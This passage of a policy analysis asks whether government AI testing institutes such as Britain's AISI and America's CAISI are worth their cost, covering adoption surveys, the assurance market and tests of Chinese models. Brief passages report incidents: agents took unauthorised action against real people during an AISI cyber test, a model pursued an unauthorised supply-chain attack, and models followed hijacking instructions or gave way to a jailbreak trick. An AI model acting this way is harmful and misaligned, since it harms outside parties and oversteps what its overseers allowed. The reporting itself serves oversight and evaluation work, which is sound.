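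This method can give NIST too much credit, because manufacturers might have paid someone else to calibrate their meters if NIST hadn't done it. NIST describes an alternative, the "counterfactual" method, which estimates whether public investment produced the technology more efficiently than private investment would have. This is a better way to judge a public institute, but it still depends on people's guesses about what private investors would have done.

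The closest precedent for AI evaluation is the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST started in 1992. TREC gives researchers who work on search engines the same documents and searches, so that they can compare their systems fairly. Anyone can download these test collections, including people who never take part. About $29 million of public money went into research on information retrieval over two decades, according to Link, Rowe and Wood (2011).

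*Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) estimated that every dollar NIST and its partners invested in TREC brought researchers in the field at least $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits, as quoted in NIST slides. The estimate came from a survey of researchers in companies and universities, whom NIST considered best able to judge whether TREC had affected their work. These researchers had also received TREC's free test collections, so they may have overstated its benefits.

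Even if the study exaggerates the benefits somewhat, TREC looks like money well spent. It supports the idea that a government can help a software industry by paying for shared tests, and the institutes' free evaluation tools could help AI developers in a similar way. But the study found benefits for people who build search systems. It doesn't show that customers trusted those systems more or used them more often.

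### Standards and growth

Economists have also tried to link technical standards to national growth. In 2005, researchers working for Britain's Department of Trade and Industry estimated that standards accounted for about 13 per cent of the growth in British labour productivity from 1948 to 2002. In 2015 the consultancy Cebr, working for the national standards body BSI, which sells standards, put the share at about 37 per cent for 1921 to 2013.

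These results are correlations over time. The number of standards and the output of an average worker both rose for most of the twentieth century, as did many other things. Growth may also cause standards, because a fast-growing industry has more new products to standardise. The two estimates differ widely even though they cover the same country and mostly overlapping periods, which is a good reason not to rely on either.

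The NIST studies were at least designed to trace benefits to particular projects, but they generally lack a comparison group, so they are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Los Angeles restaurant study. None of this work measures the effect of an AI institute. An institute's tests are not technical standards, though standards bodies may later use its methods.

### Why firms don't use AI

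If mistrust were the main barrier to AI adoption, firms that don't use AI should say so. A telephone survey commissioned by the British government covered 3,500 firms with at least five employees between February and May 2025. It found that 16 per cent used AI and another 5 per cent planned to.

The department reported that ethical concerns were the most significant barrier, but its ranking counts only the firms that had named each barrier, and few had named ethical concerns. The ranking is therefore weaker support for the committee's view than it seems. Multiplying the share of firms that named each barrier by the share of those that called it significant gives a more useful comparison.

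| Barrier | Firms that named it | Share of those that called it significant | Approximate share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use identified | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Lack of tools for developing models | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

By this measure, lack of need was about two and a half times as common as ethical concerns. Many of the ethical concerns were about lost jobs or bias in hiring, which an institute that tests for hacking and weapons risks can do little to address.

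The table may understate mistrust, because the published list of barriers had no separate entry for privacy, security or doubts about reliability. A manager who doubts that AI would do the job properly might also say that he has no use for it. In interviews with 100 of the firms, most told the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that worries about trust had not stopped or delayed them from using AI. But some said that fears about client data had prevented them from using it, and a transport business had stopped expanding a trial of AI cameras on its trucks because the cameras were unreliable.

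According to more recent figures from Britain's Office for National Statistics, 35 per cent of firms with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, almost three times the share in September 2023. That month, 41 per cent reported no barriers to adopting it. Lack of expertise was one of the most common barriers, affecting about 18 per cent of firms with 100 to 249 employees. Cost affected 7 to 14 per cent, depending on the firm's size. Firms mentioned regulation and employees' concerns less often.

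American firms give similar answers. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share of American businesses using AI was between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026. Smith (2026), in *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI*, used the bureau's data to examine why some firms in that state did not plan to use AI. Of these firms, 63 per cent said AI did not apply to their business, 22 per cent were worried about privacy or security, and 22 per cent lacked knowledge of AI. A further reason, given by 13 per cent, was that AI was not mature enough, and only 7 per cent found it too expensive.

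North Carolina's rate of AI use is within about one percentage point of the national rate, so its firms' reasons for avoiding AI may be fairly typical too. The survey's low response rate is a bigger problem. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only around 10 per cent of the businesses contacted across the country replied. That was still about 117,000 businesses, but those that didn't reply may have different reasons for avoiding AI.

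European figures seem to contradict these results. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, published by Bulgaria's chamber of commerce and industry, reports that 52.7 per cent of EU firms that had considered AI but decided against it were worried about privacy in 2025, up from 48.8 per cent in 2024. Unclear legal consequences put off 53.6 per cent, and lack of expertise put off 70.3 per cent.

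The main difference is that the North Carolina figures include firms that may never have thought seriously about AI, while the European ones cover only firms that considered and rejected it. When Euronews (2026) reported the European results as shares of all businesses, privacy and legal uncertainty each came to less than 8 per cent. So only about one in seven EU firms had considered AI and rejected it.

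Those firms most resemble the hospital in the example, because they looked at the product and hesitated. A credible test might persuade some of them. It would do little to persuade a builder who sees no use for AI, and most firms without AI are more like the builder.

Trust may have more influence on how firms use AI than on whether they use it. In June 2026, only 10 per cent of British firms using AI said they used it extensively. In the 2025 survey, 18 per cent of firms that used or planned to use text-generating AI reported significant barriers to introducing it. For AI agents, which act with less supervision, the figure was 32 per cent. A firm needs much more confidence in an agent that pays invoices than in a chatbot that helps staff draft emails, because someone reads each email before it goes out.

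Comparing countries gives no sign so far that testing has a large effect on adoption. In early 2026, 43 per cent of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, compared with about 36 per cent of British workers, even though Britain's AISI had a far larger budget than its American counterpart. The two countries also differ in income, industry and management, so this doesn't prove that AISI has no effect, but it suggests that other things matter more.

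### The £400 billion figure

The business committee estimated that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It based both figures on work by economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* that AI would raise annual growth in labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points in countries such as Britain and the United States.

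The committee's figures come from the top of that range. If £38 billion is 1.3 per cent of British output, the committee must have assumed an economy of about £2.9 trillion. Ten years of extra growth at 1.3 per cent would make that economy 13.8 per cent, or about £400 billion, larger. At 0.4 per cent, the gain would be about £12 billion in the first year and £120 billion after ten. Both calculations assume that the hours people work don't change.

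Filippucci and colleagues based their estimates mainly on how much AI improves performance on particular tasks, how much of each industry's work it could affect, and how quickly firms adopt it. They produced estimates for slow, medium and fast adoption. Government testing is not one of these inputs. The £400 billion is an estimate of what AI as a whole might add in a favourable case, and Britain could get much of it without an institute.

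Testing could still contribute to growth if it made firms adopt AI faster. Suppose it moved Britain 1 per cent of the way from the bottom of the OECD range to the top. This share is invented for illustration. Annual growth would then rise by 0.009 percentage points, and after ten years the economy would be about £2.7 billion larger than without testing. Even at £100 million a year, AISI would cost £1 billion over the decade.

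So even a small effect on adoption would make testing worth its cost. But no study has measured the effect, and it could be zero. The institute may be a good investment because it helps prevent disasters, even if it persuades no firms to buy AI.

Firms that adopt AI do not always earn more either, at least at first. In the British government's 2025 survey, 56 per cent of firms using AI said their employees had become more productive, but only 12 per cent reported higher revenue. These are the firms' own estimates, and some savings would raise profits without raising revenue. Still, it would be too optimistic to assume that every extra firm adopting AI brings a gain as large as the OECD economists predict.

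### What buyers want to know

AISI mostly tests for dangers to the public, while a firm buying AI wants to know whether it will work. When British firms described the challenges of using AI safely, they most often mentioned data security and accuracy. Large firms tended to worry more about data, and small ones about mistakes. An architecture practice wanted to know who would be liable if AI made an error in a building's design. One very small business with no plans to adopt AI said, "We would need more confidence in its reliability and accuracy."

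A firm might learn little from even a public test of accuracy, because how well a model works there depends on the firm's own data, staff and procedures. For example, a model that summarises a lawyer's emails well could summarise a doctor's notes badly.

Some firms wanted a list of approved AI tools with a good reputation. To publish one, AISI would have to certify systems as safe, which it refuses to do. A firm that saw AISI's name beside a model might also assume that the institute had checked far more than it had, and so trust the model more without good reason.

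Some government tests are closer to what buyers need. In September 2025 CAISI compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. It found that agents based on one of DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from their task. A firm choosing a model to read its incoming email could use that result. But CAISI's duties include promoting American AI, so a foreign buyer might want someone else to confirm the result.

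The institutes can also help buyers indirectly, by supplying testing methods that private firms adapt to each customer. A private firm could use AISI's free Inspect software to test a bank's chatbot on the bank's own documents, much as search companies used TREC's collections for their own research. This is the most convincing way for AISI to raise adoption without becoming a consumer watchdog, though it requires buyers willing to pay for the private tests.

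### When publishing flaws lowers trust

Testers look for faults, so their results could make people more nervous about AI. A few British firms told interviewers that media reports of hacking or unreliable AI had put them off adopting it.

Lower trust is sometimes the right response. If a test shows that a system leaks patients' records, a hospital that cancels its order lowers the national adoption rate but avoids exposing its patients. Public testing should help people trust good systems more and bad systems less, so overall trust and adoption could rise or fall.

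Vague warnings are more likely to do harm. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example is 80 per cent sure that Supplier A's software is accurate, and is ready to buy it. An institute then announces that it has found serious flaws in some medical software but doesn't name the products. If the hospital's confidence falls to 50 per cent, it will pay only £60,000. A will have to withdraw even though its software is accurate, which is the outcome testing was supposed to prevent.

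AISI's statement that it found major safety gaps in every leading model carries some of this risk. It gives buyers a reason to be careful but doesn't help them choose between models. Results for named products, like those NIST publishes for face recognition, would be more useful. AISI often has good security reasons for withholding details, but it could sometimes name a model and say how hard its safeguards were to defeat without explaining how to defeat them. A developer whose model did badly might then stop cooperating.

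There is little direct evidence of how AI buyers react to public test results. British firms' use of AI rose quickly while AISI was reporting flaws, so its findings did not cause a general retreat. But use might have risen faster without them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee believes that recent incidents involving AI agents have damaged trust. The Office for National Statistics collected its latest adoption figures in June 2026, before most of those incidents became public. Later surveys may show whether firms became more cautious, but it will be hard to tell whether they were reacting to the incidents or to the institutes' tests.

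## Whether an institute strengthens a country in the global AI economy

An institute could help its country even if it doesn't persuade any domestic firms to use AI. Ministers hope it will create export business, attract skilled people, influence technical standards and win better treatment from the companies that build frontier models. Some of these gains are real, but most of the evidence comes from governments that want credit for them, and it is often hard to tell what would have happened without an institute.

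### The assurance industry

Britain had about 524 companies working in AI assurance in 2024, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The industry employs about 12,500 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added that year (what the companies produced minus what they bought from others). The government believes Britain's assurance market is larger, relative to its economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France.

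These figures depend on what counts as an assurance company. Elsewhere in the document, the government estimates that Britain has 161 assurance firms, and it does not explain the difference there. It also says independent firms make up a relatively small part of the market. Much of the £1.01 billion presumably comes from companies that check AI as a sideline or check their own systems. The Commons business committee hopes to turn the independent inspectors, a smaller group, into an export industry.

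The forecast is even less certain. The government expects the industry to add more than £18.8 billion a year by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. In the UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance*, the minister Feryal Clark was more cautious, writing "as much as" £18.8 billion. Ten months earlier, her department had forecast £6.5 billion for the same year, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth*. The lower forecast requires growth of about 18 per cent a year from 2024, and the higher one about 30 per cent. Clark's foreword to the roadmap doesn't explain the method or why the figure nearly tripled, so £18.8 billion is best treated as an optimistic estimate.

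The £18.8 billion figure seems optimistic. Each worker in the industry now adds about £81,000 a year, so by a rough estimate the industry would need about 230,000 workers to reach that figure at the current rate. Assurance firms already tell the government that they struggle to find people who know enough about both AI and the law.

The global projection covers a much wider industry than the British figure. *Assuring Growth*, a memo by Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy lists among its work, cites new modelling that puts the market for "AI assurance technology" at $276 billion by 2030. That market includes security, authentication, risk management and research on making AI behave as intended, along with auditing. Market size also usually means total sales, not value added, so dividing the British figure by the global one wouldn't give Britain's share.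 The memo argues for public investment in the industry, and a large number helps that argument.

AISI can't have created much of the industry that existed in 2024. The institute was only about a year old then and tested for a few severe risks, while clients also pay for checks on bias, performance and data protection. Britain's large accounting, legal and consulting firms would have sold such checks anyway.

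AISI may contribute more to future growth by giving firms free testing software and better methods, and by training people who later join them. If the assurance industry grew to £6.5 billion and AISI were responsible for 5 per cent of the growth (a share invented for this example), its contribution would be worth about £275 million a year, roughly four times its annual budget before the October increase. But most of the people in the jobs this created would otherwise have worked elsewhere. If they would have produced nine-tenths as much in those other jobs, the economy would gain only about £28 million a year, which is less than AISI costs. Growth in the assurance industry is therefore a weak reason to fund AISI, though it is a welcome side effect.

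A law that required independent checks, as the business committee wants, would bring assurance firms more customers. Every audit would count as output in the official figures, whether or not it found anything useful, and AI developers would bear the cost. Exports are a clearer gain because foreign customers pay for them. The government has commissioned research on how British assurance might interact with the EU's AI Act, and strict European rules may help British exporters more than a strict British law would.

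A more immediate problem, which the government admits, is that buyers can't easily judge the quality of assurance services. The government cites a World Privacy Forum report that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. AISI could help by showing what a sound test looks like. But the government's roadmap for the industry relies mainly on an £11 million innovation fund and a consortium that will write a code of ethics and a list of skills. After the October 2026 Budget, techUK, a named partner in the roadmap, pointed out that it still had no dedicated funding line. AISI received £120 million in the same Budget, which suggests that ministers value it mostly for security.

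### Skilled people and company offices

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has hired quickly. AISI says its technical team had more than 30 researchers by May 2024, including leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. The team has since passed 100. Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, described its staff in *Our 2025 year in review* as people with experience at the frontier of AI "drawn from around the world". Some of them would probably have worked in California if AISI had not offered them an unusual job in London.

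How much Britain gains from AISI's researchers depends on where they go when they leave. Britain keeps their skills if they start a testing firm there, but loses them if they move to San Francisco. AISI does not appear to publish figures on where its former staff go. It also hires from the same small group of specialists as British companies, so some of its recruits are a loss to firms already short of staff.

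There is little sign that AI companies chose London because of AISI. DeepMind's founders started the company there in 2010, 13 years before the institute existed. OpenAI announced its London office in June 2023, a few months before AISI opened, and emphasised the city's talent. OpenAI and Anthropic have also opened offices in Zurich, although Switzerland does not belong to the international network of institutes. In 2024 AISI announced an office in San Francisco, which would bring its testers closer to the developers.

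An institute could still influence a close decision about where to open an office. A company that employs safety researchers may prefer a city where its researchers can meet government specialists and where it can hire some of them. Economists could measure this by comparing the growth of AI companies' offices in London with growth in similar cities before and after 2023, though AISI's effect would be hard to separate from that of London's universities and investors.

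There is better evidence that an institute attracts research money. AISI runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. The fund had more than £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft and public bodies in Canada and Australia also contributed. OpenAI probably would not have given this money to a British government programme without an institute to run it. But the first 60 grants went to projects in eight countries, so only part of the money stayed in Britain. AISI also now receives research funding from companies whose products it tests.

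### Inspect

AISI's most widely reusable product is Inspect, the testing software it released in spring 2024. A tester writes a task, and Inspect gives it to a model, lets the model use tools, records what the model does and scores the result. AISI has since added dozens of ready-made tests, software for isolating AI agents from other computers, and a tool for analysing long records of what an agent did.

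The American institute also uses Inspect. For its report on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) ran its tests of AI agents with one of Inspect's built-in agents. Shared software matters because a model's score depends partly on the program that runs it. CAISI noted that its scores on a well-known programming benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and how much text it lets a model process. If two institutes use the same software and limits, they can be more confident that a difference in scores comes from the models.

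Britain earns nothing directly from Inspect because anyone can download it free. It gains some influence as researchers abroad get used to British methods. British assurance firms can build services on the software, but so can American firms. Developers already had other free testing tools before Inspect, including one from the research group EleutherAI and one from OpenAI. AISI's main advantage was that it could pay engineers to maintain the software and had no model of its own to promote.

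### What the network of institutes has agreed

An international network founded in 2024 connects institutes in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute. China and India are not members, though India has an institute. In December 2025, the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

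The members have mostly worked on testing methods. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* describes exercises with participants from ten countries. One covered tests in different languages, and in another the institutes worked out how to test AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. A single institute would find the language exercise difficult, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in a language that the developer's staff don't speak.

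In July 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests in which software, often another AI model, scores each answer without a human judge. The guide should help outside evaluators who assess AI for governments and businesses, according to the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Assurance firms may therefore benefit too.

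This is useful but modest, because the guide covers how to run a test but not which results should stop a release. After the San Diego meeting, the AI Security Institute reported that the members had also not settled how to evaluate a complete AI system, which combines a model with other software and data. Most businesses buy complete systems, so they would gain more from agreement on how to evaluate those.

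The network could help developers much more if governments accepted one another's tests. If ten countries each wanted 30 days with a new model and tested it one after another, the developer would wait 300 days. The wait would be only 30 days if they all accepted one test or tested at the same time. Developers don't face this delay while testing is voluntary and few governments ask for early access. But if several countries made testing compulsory, common methods would make it easier for them to avoid repeating one another's work.

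It is unclear which members have gained influence from the network. Britain coordinates it, and techUK calls AISI a "genuine source of technical expertise and influence". But CAISI (2026) wrote that the members' early consensus on testing reflected many of its own efforts, and that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Both countries may have gained influence, since their institutes have tested more frontier models than the others. The other members probably have more influence inside the network than they would have alone, though its guidance is not binding.

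### Countries without leading developers

Few countries other than the United States and China have companies that build frontier models. A government without such a company has little to offer foreign developers except access to its market and the skills of its testers, which it can trade for early access to new models.

AISI's access to Mythos Preview shows that an institute can help a country get access to an unreleased model, but the institutes in Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea did not get it, so having an institute is not enough. AISI was larger and better funded than most, had started earlier, and employed people whom the developers already knew. A country that spends a tenth as much may get no access at all, because a developer concerned about leaks will probably share an unreleased model with very few governments.

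Smaller institutes can gain in other ways. Australia agreed with AISI in May 2026 to share research findings and collaborate on testing methods, and it helped write the network's guide. Canada, a partner of AISI since 2024, supports the Alignment Project through its research institute CIFAR. Japan takes part in the joint tests. Singapore's institute publishes the network's guide and several network test reports on its website, which gives a small country a visible part in the work.

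Countries with smaller institutes can get technical knowledge from larger ones at low cost, and can specialise. Singapore has little reason to repeat all of AISI's cyber tests if AISI shares the results. It could learn more by testing whether safeguards work in the languages its people use. Those findings would give it something to trade with larger institutes, but little leverage if a developer refused to cooperate.

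Access also depends on whether an institute can handle dangerous models safely. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, an attack on software that other organisations rely on. AISI has since changed its security. Disclosing the incident probably helped preserve trust, but Britain could lose the reputation it wanted AISI to build if a worse accident happened.

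### The credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give a new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits are not a reward for AISI's work, although they could be mistaken for one. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats and will receive £100 million of public money. Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research are also partners.

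The Treasury called the companies' support a vote of confidence in British AI talent and in Britain's work on biological threats. It did not mention AISI's tests as a reason. Three years of cooperation with AISI may have made the deal easier, since both companies had already worked with British officials on biological risks. But AI companies give credits to many customers and researchers, so Britain might have received some without an institute.

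The credits are also worth less than £200 million in cash. They let the lab use the companies' models without paying, and their value is probably calculated at ordinary prices, which are higher than the companies' own costs. The total could also be lower, because the figure is "up to" £200 million. If the lab would otherwise have bought only £40 million of AI services, most of the remaining £160 million would pay for use it did not think worth buying. The companies gain as well, because government scientists will build their work around these models and may find it hard to switch later.

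This creates a conflict for the government. If AISI found a serious flaw in an OpenAI model and the company resisted fixing it, ministers who wanted to criticise the company publicly would know that a prominent national laboratory relies on its help. Nobody has shown that the credits influenced a test, and the lab is separate from AISI. The government could reduce the risk by publishing the terms of the deal and making sure the lab can switch suppliers.

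A supplier or its government can also cut off access. AISI lost access for 17 days in autumn 2026. The same could happen to the lab, which would have more trouble than AISI if it had to stop in the middle of an experiment. Credits are useful while they last, but they give Britain little bargaining power.

### How CAISI tests Chinese models

The United States already has leading developers, so it uses its institute differently. Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results, and to study how widely people use foreign AI and what security risks this creates. CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models.

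| Published | Chinese model | Main tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks, compared with four American models | The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cyber, software, science and mathematics | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
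| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with AISI) | Writing cyberattacks, and a simulated company network | Well behind the leading American models |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

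The test of DeepSeek V4 Pro has a more careful design. CAISI adapted a method that examiners use to compare students who answer questions of different difficulty. It gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of tasks that V4 would solve half the time. V4 was similar in ability to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

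V4 matched American models that were only two months old, according to DeepSeek's own figures. Both sets of results could be accurate, because they come from different tests. V4 did almost as well as GPT-5.5 in mathematics, and it scored 90 per cent to GPT-5.5's 96 on difficult science questions. But it scored only 32 per cent to 71 on hacking challenges, and 44 per cent to 78 on a private test of translating programs between programming languages. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight in its average, so a university that wants help with mathematics may see almost no gap, while a software company could see a larger gap than the average.

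The joint test of Kimi K3 came a week after Moonshot AI released the model. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, partly because it had beaten the best American models in a test of designing website interfaces. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that it was far behind them in hacking. The testers gave models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser and measured how far each got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It never ran code of its own choice on the target, while the American models did so for an average of 20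 of the 41 flaws.

On AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never prevented an attempt. The testers called the results preliminary. They had disabled the American models' safeguards, so the comparison doesn't show which models are easier to misuse, only which are more capable.

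### Whether these tests are credible abroad

Foreign buyers have reason to be suspicious of CAISI's evaluations. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results, Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". That warning would also apply to a British or Japanese customer of OpenAI. CAISI's duties also include resisting foreign regulation that American officials consider burdensome, so it both evaluates AI products and defends the companies that sell them.

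An evaluation's choice of questions can favour one side even when its findings are accurate. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party claims as American models did. It later found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but 7 per cent when asked in English. A buyer in Brazil may also want to know whether American models repeat American political claims, which these evaluations don't measure.

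The measurements are more defensible than Lutnick's language. In the DeepSeek V4 test, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and used the settings DeepSeek recommended. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to confirm that it was running the model properly. Some tests were private, which prevents developers from training a model on the answers but also stops DeepSeek from checking CAISI's work.

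CAISI has also published results that don't suit American sellers. V4 was cheaper than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the cost finding that officials had highlighted in 2025. In July 2026, NIST (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant to hijacking and to attacks on its safeguards than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI would probably have left these findings out if it were simply advertising American models.

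Independent tests give broadly similar results. The AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI's figure of eight months is slightly higher, but it also covers mathematics, science and other fields. The difference is too small to suggest bias.

British participation probably made the Kimi K3 result more persuasive. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported the result in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), although its owner, Alibaba, builds AI models itself. One newspaper article is weak evidence of trust abroad. Britain is not neutral either, because AISI depends on American companies for early access to their models. But the British government gains less than the American government when a customer picks an American model.

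The Kimi K3 test came out at a politically sensitive time. The Trump administration was considering penalties for Chinese companies that train models on the output of American ones, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. The results didn't clearly help either side. Kimi K3's weakness made it look less threatening to American companies, but it also looked more dangerous because it could attack a small, poorly defended network and its safeguards didn't resist.

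CAISI would face a harder case if a European regulator declared an American model unsafe. It would have to assess the evidence while its own government expected it to oppose the decision, and even a correct verdict in the company's favour would look like lobbying. CAISI could protect its credibility by publishing its methods and data, and by letting an institute from a third country repeat the test. That credibility matters for American exports as well as for safety, because a favourable result would do little for an American company if foreign buyers didn't believe it.

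It is not clear that these tests have won American companies any customers. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025, and that people downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking less than a twentieth as often in its first month as OpenAI's open-weight model, but both figures cover downloads made before CAISI published its evaluation of the model. Many customers choose Chinese models because they are cheap and run on the customer's own computers, and a bad score in hacking challenges won't change that. Private evaluators also compare Chinese and American models on ordinary tasks, so CAISI adds most where it can test American models without their safeguards or examine security problems that private rankings don't cover.

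### Symbolic, duplicated or dependent

Some institutes may be mostly symbolic. A government can announce one to show that it takes AI seriously, then give it few staff and no access to new models. One useful test is whether anyone has changed a decision because of an institute's work. AISI meets this test because developers have fixed flaws it found and CAISI uses its software. Australia's institute opened only in 2026, so it is too early to judge.

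Some of the duplication between institutes is useful. If AISI and CAISI test a model separately and agree, outsiders can trust the result more than if either had worked alone. Such confirmation is especially valuable for American tests of Chinese models. Duplication is wasteful when ten small institutes each build the same basic test and none has the staff to do it well. Shared software and joint exercises reduce that waste, and countries can reduce it further by specialising.

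Dependence is the most serious objection for Britain. UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, warned before the Budget that the country risked "becoming a vassal state" because it relies on foreign technology, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). AISI can't solve this problem because it tests other countries' models and does not build an alternative. The government's £60 million increase for its Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, addresses it more directly, though techUK called the money "modest by global AI investment standards".

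But AISI did not cause the dependence either. British firms would buy American AI whether or not the government tested it. Without AISI, officials would know less about what they were buying and how much losing access would matter. Tests of open-weight models help them judge this, because if Washington blocked access to a new American model, a British company could switch to an open-weight one and run it on its own computers. AISI's and CAISI's results suggest that, for many tasks, the replacement would be several months behind, and that the company would need to add its own protection against hijacking. That would be a nuisance for most companies, but a much bigger problem for a security agency that must defend against attackers who use the newest models.
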